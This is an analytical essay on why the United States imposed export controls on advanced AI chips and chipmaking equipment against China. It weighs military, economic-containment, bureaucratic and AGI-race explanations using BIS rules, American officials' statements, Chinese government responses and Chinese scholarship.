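The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) how a factory could unknowingly make a restricted chip. Customers often design the chip, and they can misstate its performance. BIS had told factories to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could also have a second company package seemingly unrestricted chips into a more powerful product.

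BIS therefore required factories and packaging companies to get a license to ship certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, unless they could rely on an approved or authorized designer or an approved packaging company. BIS said the rule was meant to make the existing controls more effective. The United States had forbidden foreign factories to make such chips for Huawei since 2020, so the rule was clearly meant to fix the enforcement of an existing ban. Any government that still supported the ban would have wanted to enforce it, whatever its reasons for supporting it.

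### Memory chips and the December 2024 rule

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. CSIS explains that earlier controls had focused on processors and given too little weight to how often a processor has to wait for data. Huawei's best AI processors used Samsung memory that Chinese companies could not yet make, so the restriction also affected AI chips designed in China. No one had evaded a rule by buying this memory, so BIS was extending the controls to a component of AI chips rather than closing a loophole.

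The agency also closed a gap in the equipment controls. According to CSIS, a company had been able to legally sell China a restricted kind of machine if it made the machine overseas and no Americans took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. BIS used new foreign direct product rules to cover such machines, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said China's response to the earlier restrictions had prompted its 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The agency wrote that Beijing was paying for chip research, building alternative factories and funding domestic equipment makers. It identified the threat as China's effort to develop an "independent and controllable" chip industry.

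In 2022 BIS had already objected to China making its own advanced chips, but it now put Chinese self-sufficiency at the center of its argument and complained that Beijing's approach harmed "the technology leadership of the United States and its allies." The containment account explains this language better than it explains anything in the 2023 rule. BIS still linked the industry to China's goal of a world-class military by 2049, as the defense account would predict, and which the law encouraged it to do.

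The agency also justified the memory controls by arguing that AI models that need such memory could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. This concern would apply even if the Chinese army never used such a model.

### The diffusion framework

On January 13, 2025, BIS announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule barred sales to adversaries such as China and Russia, capped them for about 120 countries, and exempted 18 allies.

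According to The Wire China, officials feared that China was getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and they rushed the framework out. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on it, recalled a bipartisan consensus at the end of 2024 that diversion to China was the biggest risk. On this view, the framework was meant to fix a gap in the earlier controls, as was BIS's 2023 expansion of the list of countries they covered.

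But the risk of diversion can't explain everything in the framework. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion of Advanced Artificial* (2025) lists controls on certain closed model weights, the unpublished numbers that a model learns in training. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes this as groundwork for controls on frontier models themselves. A former official told the Carnegie researchers that the strategy was like building "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers," in which American companies would run the largest clusters and keep them in trusted countries.

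The framework had a broader aim than the October 2022 rule because it would have influenced where the world built its most advanced AI. The race account explains this aim better than it explains the earlier repairs to the rules, and it fits the urgency that one official expressed to the Financial Times that month. But a government could want to limit the spread of dangerous AI, as it does with nuclear technology, without believing that AGI was near.

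The political calendar better explains the timing. BIS issued the memory, foundry and diffusion rules in the administration's last seven weeks, when outgoing officials had an obvious reason to finish pending work. But Gibson Dunn describes the diffusion framework as the product of a broad interagency process, so officials had presumably been working on it well before the election.

### Pressures to keep expanding

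Some of the growth was planned. The Carnegie researchers report that officials decided to update the controls gradually, about once a year, as chips improved. The 4,800 limit stayed in place, as Estevez had expected, so the updates added restrictions around it. A yearly review gives staff a reason to look for gaps, and they will usually find some, so it can keep producing new rules even if nobody changes the goal.

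The House Foreign Affairs Committee, under the Republican Michael McCaul, added to the pressure in 2023 by publishing a review that accused BIS of "too often" putting individual companies' commercial interests before national security. After that, an official who left a loophole open could expect public criticism, while an overly strict rule mostly hurt companies. But one member of Congress wrote to BIS on behalf of a constituent who considered the 2022 rule too broad and feared that Chinese products would replace American ones.

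The foreign direct product rule also made the controls easier to expand. After using it against Huawei and Russia, BIS wrote new versions for AI chips and supercomputers in 2022, extended the AI chip version to more countries in 2023, and added versions for equipment in 2024. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the Biden team "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go." The rule can reach nearly every advanced chip factory, and it let BIS restrict foreign ones without waiting for their governments to agree. That helps explain how far the controls reached, but the rule did not determine which products officials chose to restrict.

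### Drift or persistence?

Momentum explains the first decision poorly. Allison thought organizations change dramatically only after major crises, when their usual procedures have undeniably failed. No such crisis over AI chips had occurred when the Principals Committee approved the strategy in 2021, and the exercises around Taiwan were still a year away. The plan came from people who had recently arrived from a think tank and a commission. Commerce, whose routines should have mattered most, was among the doubters. Existing legal tools made the plan practical, but officials still had to decide to use them against ordinary commercial buyers.

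Bargaining is a better explanation than routine because it accounts for the delay and the caution. But the people who bargain have their own purposes, so a bargaining explanation has to be combined with one of the other accounts. Bargaining theory can also be too flexible. It would have explained the outcome just as easily if Treasury had won and Nvidia had kept selling the A100. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of Allison's theory and concluded that it needed substantial reformulation.

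The later rules fit the momentum account better, but closing a loophole is weak evidence for it. An official with a fixed goal would close the loophole, and so might an agency that was merely used to writing rules. What officials chose not to restrict is better evidence. In 2023 BIS exempted chips that scored below 4,800 if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centers. It also said that it had not intended the controls to affect China's production of older chips. These choices suggest that officials were still trying to limit China's supply of computing power for training advanced AI. The loophole closures don't show whether they wanted to do so for military advantage, economic advantage or a lead in AGI.

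The diffusion framework is the best candidate for an example of drift, because BIS started with a smuggling problem and ended up rationing chips to most of the world. Allison also predicted that organizations would keep a program going after it stopped being worthwhile. The framework had no time to become routine, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, four months after BIS issued it. The administration's AI plan that July did not call for removing the older controls.

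## US officials on whether the controls were meant to hold back China's economy

By the end of Biden's term, BIS was openly complaining about China's drive to make its own chips. Critics had argued since 2022 that Washington wanted to contain China, but they meant different things by it. In the strong version of this argument, slowing China's growth was itself the goal, and the military argument was secondary or a cover story. In the weak version, officials wanted a military advantage and accepted that getting it meant slowing a technology with uses throughout the economy.

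Suppose Nvidia could make an AI chip that shut down whenever the Chinese military used it, or used a model trained on it. An official who wanted only to limit China's military would let Chinese banks and shops buy as many as they liked, but one who wanted to hold back China's economy would still refuse. No such chip existed in 2022, so both officials would have supported the same ban.

Only the strong version differs from the defense account about officials' motive. The weak version assumes the same motive and adds only that officials knew civilians would bear much of the harm, so evidence for it doesn't show that the military rationale was insincere.

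Some officials may not have separated protecting US security from holding back China's economy. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Trump's 2017 National Security Strategy treated China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. Anyone who believed that had a defense reason to slow China's growth and could sincerely cite security as the motive.

### The denials of April 2023

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen gave the fullest denial on April 20, 2023. In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, she said the government had not designed export controls and similar measures to gain a competitive advantage or to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization." She conceded that the measures might have economic effects, but said that concerns about security and values were the only motive. She also said that a growing China that played by the rules was good for the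 United States, and that fully separating the two economies would be disastrous for both.

A week later, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) said the administration was protecting foundational technologies with "a small yard and high fence," meaning strict controls on a small set of technologies. He rejected Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade" and said the controls would stay focused on "technology that could tilt the military balance."

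Such denials are weak evidence on their own. Yellen's department had also argued for milder controls and lost. She may have described her own motives accurately, but her statements are weaker evidence of what motivated the NSC staff who shaped the rule.

Sullivan was better placed to know, and most of his speech was about the economy. He was clearly worried about economic competition with China. He said that China had subsidized key industries on a massive scale and that the United States had lost competitiveness in technologies that would define the future. But he proposed to respond by investing at home and with allies, and he presented export controls separately, as a security measure.

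His metaphor also puts no limit on the size of the yard. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a scholarly article on the lessons of CoCom, argues that even a small yard grows over time and that the current one already has. Paul Triolo agrees, writing in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that BIS has added more than a thousand Chinese firms to its lists since 2022 and that the government never clearly defined "advanced" technology. In his reading, Washington treated so many fields, including biotechnology and green technology, as security imperatives that the yard came to include entire supply chains for medicines, electric cars and batteries.

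But officials can call a technology imperative without banning its export. The main rules BIS aimed at China in 2022, 2023 and 2024 covered chips, computing and chipmaking equipment. We would expect officials who were closing gaps to expand the rules within one industry, while a government trying to slow China's whole economy would have had reason to restrict other industries too.

"I don't want to contain China," Biden said in Vietnam in September 2023, according to WRVO's *Biden denies improved ties with China's adversaries is meant to contain Beijing* (2023). He was answering a question about his diplomacy in Asia, not about chips, so his denial is less relevant to the export controls than it sounds.

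At his first press conference as president, in March 2021, Joe Biden said China aimed to become the wealthiest and most powerful country in the world, and that this was "not going to happen on my watch." The reason he gave, the South China Morning Post reported, was that the United States would keep growing. Without that reason, the quote can be misread as support for the view that the United States meant to hold back China's economy.

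### Biden's instructions

The best-known evidence against the denials is Biden's reported instruction to "go for the jugular." The Wire China published it in 2025, citing four unnamed people with knowledge of his instructions. Former officials, also unnamed, recalled him telling his staff to "use a scalpel" and "be surgical" with the chip controls.

The two instructions are compatible, because the first concerned economic and technological competition with China more broadly. Biden could have meant subsidies, investment or trade policy. Four sources make it fairly likely that he used the phrase, but the published account doesn't include the date or what prompted it. The phrase shows that Biden, who had to approve the policy, was eager to beat China economically. That makes an economic motive for the controls more plausible, but it doesn't show that he approved them for that reason.

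The request for surgical controls is some evidence against the strong version, since a president who wanted to slow China's growth would have had less reason to ask for restraint. But narrow controls can still have an economic purpose, and a president with that aim might ask for them to limit the damage to American companies and allies.

### Raimondo before and after the rule

In September 2021, a year before the rule and soon after the Principals Committee had approved the chip strategy, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told CNBC that the United States needed to work with Europe "if we really want to slow down China's rate of innovation." According to the CNBC story, which NBC Chicago carried, she also wanted to keep China from catching up in "critical areas like semiconductors" by withholding the best technology.

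Raimondo's statement is hard to reconcile with Yellen's later assurance about China's technological modernization. Her complaints in the interview were commercial, about stolen intellectual property and an uneven playing field, and the story does not quote her on weapons. Her statement is some of the better public evidence for an economic motive because she made it before the controls existed, when she had no rule to defend in court or to allies. However, her department later favored milder limits than the NSC did, so she was not the main force behind the policy. Slowing innovation in chips is also a narrower aim than slowing China's growth.

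Once the controls were in place, she gave the military reason for them. "We cannot let China get these chips. Period," she told a defense forum in December 2023 (Martin, 2023). She told the chip executives present that national security mattered more than their short-term revenue. In Manila the following March, she said that China could not have the most sophisticated American technology "for their military advancement" (Fortune, 2024). She may have had both reasons all along, or she may have adopted the official rationale once she had to defend the rule.

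In December 2024, a few weeks before leaving office, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appeared to dismiss the export controls altogether. She told The Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch 2024, *Raimondo*). In the same interview, she described the controls as little more than "speed bumps," though she still thought it important to keep sensitive technology from Beijing.

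Her remark concerned whether holding China back could work, so it does not rule out that officials had tried. Even the strong version could be true, if she had watched an attempt fail. But the remark makes it unlikely that she still thought lasting damage to China's economy was achievable. Earlier that month BIS had restricted high-bandwidth memory and listed 140 more organizations, so she was overseeing new controls while expecting them only to delay China. A delay is useful for keeping a military lead but less useful for permanently handicapping a rival's economy. She was also defending the CHIPS Act, which Trump had attacked during the election campaign, so she had a reason to rank it above export controls.

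### Dean Ball's "nice lie"

Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and left the administration in August 2025, spoke on the record to The Wire China, unlike the sources for Biden's instructions. He called the military explanation "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves." He argued that the Chinese military would get whatever AI it needed whether or not Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, so a ban must be about economic competition.

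Ball did not serve under Biden, so he was inferring the motive for the 2022 decision from the ban's effect. Even if a ban can't keep China's military from getting chips, officials may have believed that it would. A national ban could also slow the training of commercial models that the military might later use, even if smugglers supplied every weapons laboratory.

He also describes these people as deceiving themselves more than plotting. If he is right, many officials believed the military rationale, and it would be a mistake to look for a hidden economic plan in their papers. He is a better witness to the Trump administration, which by then was using export controls as leverage in trade talks. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that the United States had until then consistently denied using them that way.

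### Commentators who call it containment

Several writers used the word containment within weeks of the October 2022 rule. James Laurenceson, who directs a research institute on China at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote that Washington had launched a containment policy even though officials called the measures targeted. Luce (2022), in *Conter a China é, agora, objetivo explícito de Biden*, a Portuguese translation of a Financial Times column, wrote that Biden had opened a total economic war and all but committed the country to slowing China's rise. The Week's *Why is the US waging a tech war on China?* quotes the commentator Levitz as saying that official policy was now to prevent China from "achieving its development goals."

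That last claim would be true under any of the four accounts. China's development goals include making advanced chips, so a government that denies it the machines to make them is blocking a development goal, whatever its reasons. A writer in The Hill was more exact, citing Sullivan's 2022 speech about keeping as large a lead as possible and calling the policy "unabashed containment, albeit in a narrowly defined technical domain." That description is close to the weak version. So is the one in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, where Sheehan (2022) wrote that the rules aimed to "fatally undermine" China's ability to make chips.

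Gregory Allen also described an industry as the target. He told Palmer (2023), for the New York Times Magazine article *'An Act of War'*, that Washington "wanted to impact China's A.I. industry" and was restricting semiconductors to do so. He said the Trump administration had gone after companies, while Biden's was going after industries. But Allen has elsewhere explained the choice of target by military-civil fusion, so his account supports the weak version.

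In the Futurism article *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, Wilkins (2026) argues that "national security" is a vague term for protecting American economic power. He quotes a 2025 Congressional Research Service report, which found that since 2018 the US government had sought to keep its lead in chips and AI "while slowing China's development of competitive capabilities." The researchers had no policy to defend, so their summary deserves some weight. But "competitive capabilities" can be military as well as commercial, and the report was describing several years of policy rather than one decision. Wilkins also quotes Senator Chuck Schumer, who did not write the rule, calling a ban on advanced chips the best tool for outcompeting China.

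Others use "containment" to describe the controls' effects. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how Chinese developers responded. Around major US policy events, they made more copies of open AI projects to modify, with an increase of 0.143 copies per project each week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. Washington presumably did not want this side effect, so the finding cannot help identify its motive.

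Some supporters of the controls openly make an economic case for them. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* warns that selling advanced AI chips would, at best, speed up China's economic progress and make it more competitive. The think tank's director, Oren Cass, was disappointed by Sullivan's 2023 speech. In a set of responses published by Brookings, he complained that the administration was limiting itself to security restrictions when it should be separating the two economies. Advocates usually want more than they get, but Cass had no reason to help Biden look moderate by describing the policy this way.

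### What Washington left open

The US government did not try to restrict most trade with China, as it might have if it had wanted to slow China's growth. Yellen said that trade between the two countries exceeded $700 billion in 2021, and Sullivan pointed out that it set a record in 2022. That record is weaker evidence than he implied, because the controls were in force for less than three months of that year. Raimondo said in another speech that the government did not want to "decouple" the economies, and she welcomed continued academic exchanges, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

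BIS let China keep making and buying most older chips. American chip equipment companies continued to do "a ton of business in China," a person familiar with their talks with the government told The Wire China.

Nvidia's sales in China nearly tripled between 2022 and 2024 even as China's share of its revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent, which implies that the company's total sales grew almost fivefold. If sales to China had grown as fast as sales to the rest of the world, Nvidia would have sold nearly 80 percent more there in 2024. The controls may have cost Nvidia a lot of business, but they were far from closing the Chinese market.

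Not all of those sales reflect a choice by Washington, since some were of the A800 and H800, which BIS banned in 2023. The H20 sales are better evidence of such a choice, because the Biden administration knew about the chip and left it on sale throughout 2024. Still, revenue does not measure computing power, and China was buying much weaker chips than American companies were. A government pursuing containment might also allow such sales to keep Chinese customers dependent on American products.

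The main reply is that the choice of sector matters more than its size. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, told Palmer that Washington had picked technologies in which China should not advance, and that these "happen to be the areas that will power future economic growth." Palmer notes that scientists use advanced computing to find new drugs and model the climate as well as to simulate missiles. Restricting a small share of trade could therefore do great damage. For example, if AI would have added half a percentage point a year to China's growth, losing that growth for a decade would leave its economy about 5 percent smaller.

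Kilcrease's point refutes the argument that the controls were too small to be containment. But it can't establish the strong version of the containment explanation, because advanced computing also matters militarily. Controls on products whose economic and military importance differ would be a more useful test.

| Product | Economic importance to China | Military reason to restrict it | Treatment in October 2022 |
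|---|---|---|---|
| Older chips for cars and appliances | High | Weak | Mostly left open |
| Supercomputers | Low in sales | Strong | Restricted |
| Advanced AI chips | Potentially very high | Strong | Restricted |
| Advanced flash memory | High | Weaker than for processors | Factories restricted |
| Supplies for Chinese makers of chip equipment | High in the long run | Indirect | Restricted, even for older chips |

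The treatment of older chips and supercomputers fits a military aim better than an aim of slowing China's growth, while the restrictions on AI chips fit either aim. The restrictions on flash memory and Chinese equipment makers are harder to explain on military grounds alone. They suggest that at least some officials also wanted to keep Chinese companies behind in advanced computing for commercial reasons, and Raimondo's 2021 interview supports the same conclusion. But the choices BIS made in 2022 are much better evidence that officials wanted to win in one strategic industry than that they wanted to slow the growth of China's whole economy.

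## What Chinese officials say the controls are for

Chinese officials reject the military explanation. Since the day after BIS released the October 2022 rule, they have accused Washington of using national security as an excuse to hold China back. They are the best-known advocates of the containment account, but they also have the most to gain if other governments believe it.

### "Sci-tech hegemony"

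On October 8, 2022, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, about the new chip rule and the blacklisting of 13 more Chinese companies, including the drone maker DJI. She replied that the United States was abusing export controls "to maintain its sci-tech hegemony," according to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*. She said the policy would hurt American companies too and could not hold back China's development.

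Two days later, a Chinese Commerce Ministry official also called the controls an act of "scientific and technological hegemony," according to Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US' chip export controls* (2022). *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022* records Mao accusing Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security and imposing curbs "for political purposes."

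One of the three claims in the charge of hegemony is that the United States wants to protect its position at the top of the industry. American officials had said much the same. Three weeks earlier, Sullivan had announced that the aim was "as large of a lead as possible." The two governments disagree about the purpose of that lead. If the purpose is profit, the policy is odd, because it reduces American companies' sales, as Mao pointed out. It would make commercial sense only if it delayed Chinese competitors long enough to make up for the lost customers.

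Chinese officials also claim that Washington has stretched national security to cover ordinary trade. The claim has some merit, at least legally, because BIS had to tie civilian chip factories to nuclear weapons and missiles before it could use some of its powers. But even if the claim is true, it doesn't favor the containment account, because US officials might stretch a legal category for military reasons, or an agency might do it out of habit.

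The remaining claim is that the United States is blocking China's development. Chinese officials rarely say whether they mean that this is the effect of the controls or their aim. The claim amounts to the containment account only if they mean the aim. As a description of the effect, it is compatible with all four accounts, because the controls did deny China technology it wanted.

Domestic politics also affected what officials said that month. ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls* describes the early reaction as surprisingly muted and notes that the Communist Party was holding its national congress. Officials in Beijing had no interest in publicizing a setback to one of the Party's core goals. They mostly attacked the security justification and warned of damage to the world economy, and said less about the damage to China.

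### The complaint to the World Trade Organization

On December 12, 2022, China brought a case against the controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO). China called the controls "trade protectionism" and urged Washington to give up its "zero-sum game mentality," according to *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022). The case concerns the export controls, not the subsidies in the CHIPS Act, which China had criticized separately.

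China had to frame its complaint in terms of trade law, just as BIS had to frame its rule in terms of weapons. That explains China's use of "protectionism," a strange word for a policy that stops American companies from selling their products. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the provisions that China invoked, including the rules that a WTO member must treat all other members alike, must not restrict exports through quotas or licenses, and must administer its trade rules impartially.

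Kanth reports that Chinese representatives made a more specific complaint at a WTO meeting that November, saying the United States was using the foreign direct product rule to impose its own export policy on other countries. That fairly describes what the rule does, but it doesn't explain why Washington wanted the policy.

The United States answered that the WTO had no right to decide the matter. WTO treaties let a member take certain actions that it considers necessary for its essential security. In a letter about the case, the American ambassador, Pagán (2023), wrote that national security issues are "not susceptible to review" in WTO disputes. *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) reports that the US delegation had gone further at a meeting in January 2023, saying that "it was a mistake to begin adjudicating national security at the WTO."

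Washington had used the same defense for President Trump's 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminum. A WTO panel rejected that defense three days before China filed its complaint, finding that the United States had not imposed the tariffs during a war or other "emergency in international relations," as the relevant part of the exception requires. The United States dismissed the ruling. Because it invoked national security even for steel from its allies, it may not be sincere when it invokes it for chips. But it would have had the same legal reason to refuse review if its concern about chips was entirely military, because arguing the merits would have conceded that the WTO could judge them.

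USTR still lists the chip case as pending, and the entries on its page are replies to governments that asked to join the consultations. No panel has examined the American justification, so the dispute has produced no findings about motive.

### Xi's charge of containment

On March 6, 2023, Xi Jinping himself told a group of political advisers from the business world that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, as translated in Wong, Zhai and Areddy's *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (2023). The Wall Street Journal reporters noted that Xi had generally avoided criticizing the United States directly in public.

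He did not mention chips in the sentence, though people often quote it as his verdict on the chip controls. The Chinese readout on the state broadcaster's website, 央视网's *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调* (2023), shows that he was describing the five years since the 2017 Party congress. That period includes the trade war and the first restrictions on Huawei, and most of it came before the October 2022 rule. He was also explaining a weak economy to business people. Growth had been 3 percent in 2022, and he blamed the pandemic and other economic pressures as well as the West.

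State media softened the remark for foreign readers. *Xi reaffirms support for private sector* (Xu, 2023), China Daily's English report, said only that Western countries "have tried to contain and suppress China." Another China Daily page carried the full Chinese text but left the sentence out of the English summary directly below it. Xi was therefore probably not using the remark mainly to pressure Washington. The remark is better evidence of what he believed, or wanted Chinese companies to believe, than a spokesperson's reply to a foreign reporter. An analysis in China Leadership Monitor quotes it as a sign that China's leaders "seem increasingly consumed with confronting perceived obstacles" to the country's rise.

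### From chips to AI

By January 2025, AI had become central to Chinese officials' accusations. BIS had just announced the diffusion framework, which sorted countries into tiers. According to *China voices opposition to US new export rules* (Mo, 2025), Guo Jiakun, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said the United States was "imposing hierarchy in the AI field" to maintain its hegemony. He said the fundamental purpose was to deprive China and many other developing countries of their right to technological progress. This was a clearer statement about the aim than Mao's comments in 2022, which were mainly about harm to companies and supply chains.

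In April, China's State Council Information Office (2025) repeated the charge in *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations*, a white paper that formally states government policy. The office wrote that Washington was creating "a tiered structure within the realm of AI." It also said the controls had spread from chips to manufacturing, outsourcing and software, and now covered almost the whole semiconductor industry.

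Beijing published the white paper during a tariff fight, and some of its evidence is poor. The office claimed that the October 2022 rule caused China's imports of American semiconductors to fall by 23 percent that year. But the rule was in force for at most 86 days of 2022. If imports had otherwise matched those of 2021, even a complete halt to American chip sales from October 7 would have cut the annual total by only about 24 percent. The rule restricted only a small part of that trade, so most of the fall must have had other causes.

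The white paper is more persuasive on steel. It points out that the Defense Department had told the Commerce Department that imports were not keeping it from getting the steel and aluminum it needed, and that Washington lifted the tariffs on Canada and Mexico only after it got what it wanted in trade talks. This is good evidence that an American government has used national security as a pretext. It makes it more plausible that the chip controls were also imposed on a pretext, but different officials imposed them under a different president.

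Officials were using much the same language in late 2026. On November 17, Guo called the new US rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The same day, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the United States had "generalized the concept of national security," Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Both ministries said the rule went against understandings between the two countries. Xi and Trump were due to meet within days, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026), so Beijing also had a bargaining reason to object loudly.

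None of these officials attributed the controls to a race for AGI, although they had opportunities to do so. The November rule's title includes "super intelligence," the Trump administration's current name for AI in general, but Guo did not address the phrase in the reported answer. When a reporter asked Mao in June 2026 about the view that China and the United States were now rivals in a global AI race, she answered that AI should not become a domain of confrontation among major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). The next month Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" (Michigan Public, 2026, *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI*). That is an objection to American dominance of AI, but not a claim that Washington expects a decisive breakthrough.

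Chinese officials may not think about AI in those terms. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about achieving AGI, but China as a whole is pursuing a different approach. Officials may also avoid the subject because accusing Washington of racing would invite questions about whether China is racing too. Their silence is therefore weak evidence against the race account.

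### State media and scholars

The Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, prints official statements but also publishes opinions that ministries avoid. Its former editor, Hu Xijin, wrote in October 2022 that Americans were most afraid of China's steady development, because China might overtake the United States in total GDP within ten years. His post, which ChinaTalk translated, gives the strong version of the containment account and is blunter than what Mao said.

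The newspaper has since published an explanation closer to the race account. In November 2026, *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings* (Hu and Liu, 2026) cited experts who said both American parties wanted to keep US technological superiority and limit China's progress in advanced AI. But a government could want this to benefit its army or companies without expecting AGI.

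Chinese scholars disagree with one another more than officials do. Qin and Jiang (2023), two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, describe in *拜登政府对华技术地缘政治竞争* a US attempt to break the momentum of China's rise by blockading its advanced technology and replacing its low-end production. Their colleague Zhao Minghao (2023), in *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压*, sees a narrower aim of widening the gap in chips and stalling China's chip industry. He also expected disputes with chip companies and allies to limit the policy, which matches what former Biden officials later told the Carnegie researchers about Nvidia's lobbying.

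In *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* (2025), Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye, also at Fudan, trace the policy to American panic about losing hegemony as China closes the technology gap. They think the core of the strategy has stayed the same through every change of party since 2017. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue depart further from the official line in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (2025). They treat national security as the central concern of American AI policy in Trump's second term, whereas the ministries call it a pretext.

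The closest Chinese parallel to the race account comes from Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. In *从独占幻想到全球共享*, he traces Washington's politicization of technology to a fantasy of monopolizing "singularity productivity," a new kind of productive power based on the widespread use of AI. "Singularity" usually refers to a point at which AI improves faster than people can follow. A country that thought it could monopolize this power would have a strong reason to deny chips to its rivals. But Gao's starting point is ChatGPT, which came out after the October 2022 rule, and his article is a general critique of capitalism rather than a study of how officials made the decision.

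Chinese researchers also follow the American debate, so they may be repeating ideas from it. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, an essay from Tsinghua University, Xiao observes that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many U.S. policy discussions. A center at Fudan University summarized a 2026 report by Anthropic, in which the company argued that advanced chips remain essential for training frontier models. A Chinese scholar who attributes the controls to an AI race after reading American companies' claims about one is not independently confirming that explanation.

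### What a rival's statements can prove

Chinese officials took no part in the American deliberations and would probably have condemned the controls whatever their purpose. Their statements, like American denials of containment, are weak evidence for any one explanation over the others.

Chinese officials also use the same words about unrelated matters, so the wording reveals little about the chip controls in particular. At the briefing where she first criticized the chip rule, Mao said of a United Nations vote on human rights that attempts to use Xinjiang "to suppress and contain China" would fail. In the white paper, the State Council Information Office applied its complaint about national security to TikTok, connected cars and drones as well as chips. In April 2026 Guo complained of "technological coercion" when the United States accused China of stealing the intellectual property of AI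 laboratories, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

Chinese officials' statements are much better evidence of how Beijing understood the controls, or at least how it wanted Chinese citizens to understand them, than of why the United States imposed them. They help explain China's response even if Beijing misread American motives.

Chinese officials are outsiders, but they could still be right about Washington's motive, and a government under pressure has good reason to study it closely. Their explanation can be tested against what Washington did afterward. The controls kept spreading through China's chip industry, as would be expected if the aim was to stop China from developing its own. But the Biden administration did not restrict most older chips and allowed H20 sales to continue, so the record better supports the charge that Washington wanted to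 hold back one industry than the charge that it wanted to stop China's development.

### China's response

Beijing's actions are harder to dismiss than its words because they required sacrifices. In the same March 2023 speech, Xi urged private companies to do more for technological self-reliance. Beijing was by then pushing harder to replace imported chips and AI, according to Dawn's *West, US are 'suppressing' China, accuses President Xi* (2023). In October 2022, a popular WeChat account on semiconductors had similarly advised factories producing older chips to make supporting Chinese equipment and materials their top goal, in a post translated by ChinaTalk.

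This drive suggests that Beijing expected the restrictions to last. Xi had been trying to replace American technology for years, as the NSC's supporters told the Treasury, so the controls didn't necessarily cause it. The two policies also reinforced each other, since Beijing cited the controls as a reason for self-reliance, which BIS in turn cited as a reason for more controls.

China has restricted exports too. In 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. *中美科技博弈的全球经济影响* (Cui, Jiang and Duan, 2026) treats the American chip embargo and the Chinese metal controls as parts of one contest over technology. The timing of the ban points to retaliation, but Beijing justified it as a national security measure, so Chinese officials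 know from their own practice that a security rationale can accompany other motives.

In July 2025, soon after the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. A government that believed it was in a close race to AGI would have wanted all the computing power it could get. China's leaders apparently cared more about building up domestic chipmakers, although they may also have feared hidden flaws in the chip or hoped to bargain for a better one. Their choice fits a belief that American policy threatens Chinese industry, whether Washington refuses to sell chips or uses sales to keep China dependent.

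On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft is milder than the American rules in some ways, since it exempts technology that is already public and does not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites or apps. But a month later the ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls. If preventing misuse is a legitimate reason for China to restrict AI exports, Beijing can't treat the existence of American restrictions as proof of hegemony and has to base its case on their breadth and targets.

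## Chip sales and trade bargaining in the second Trump administration

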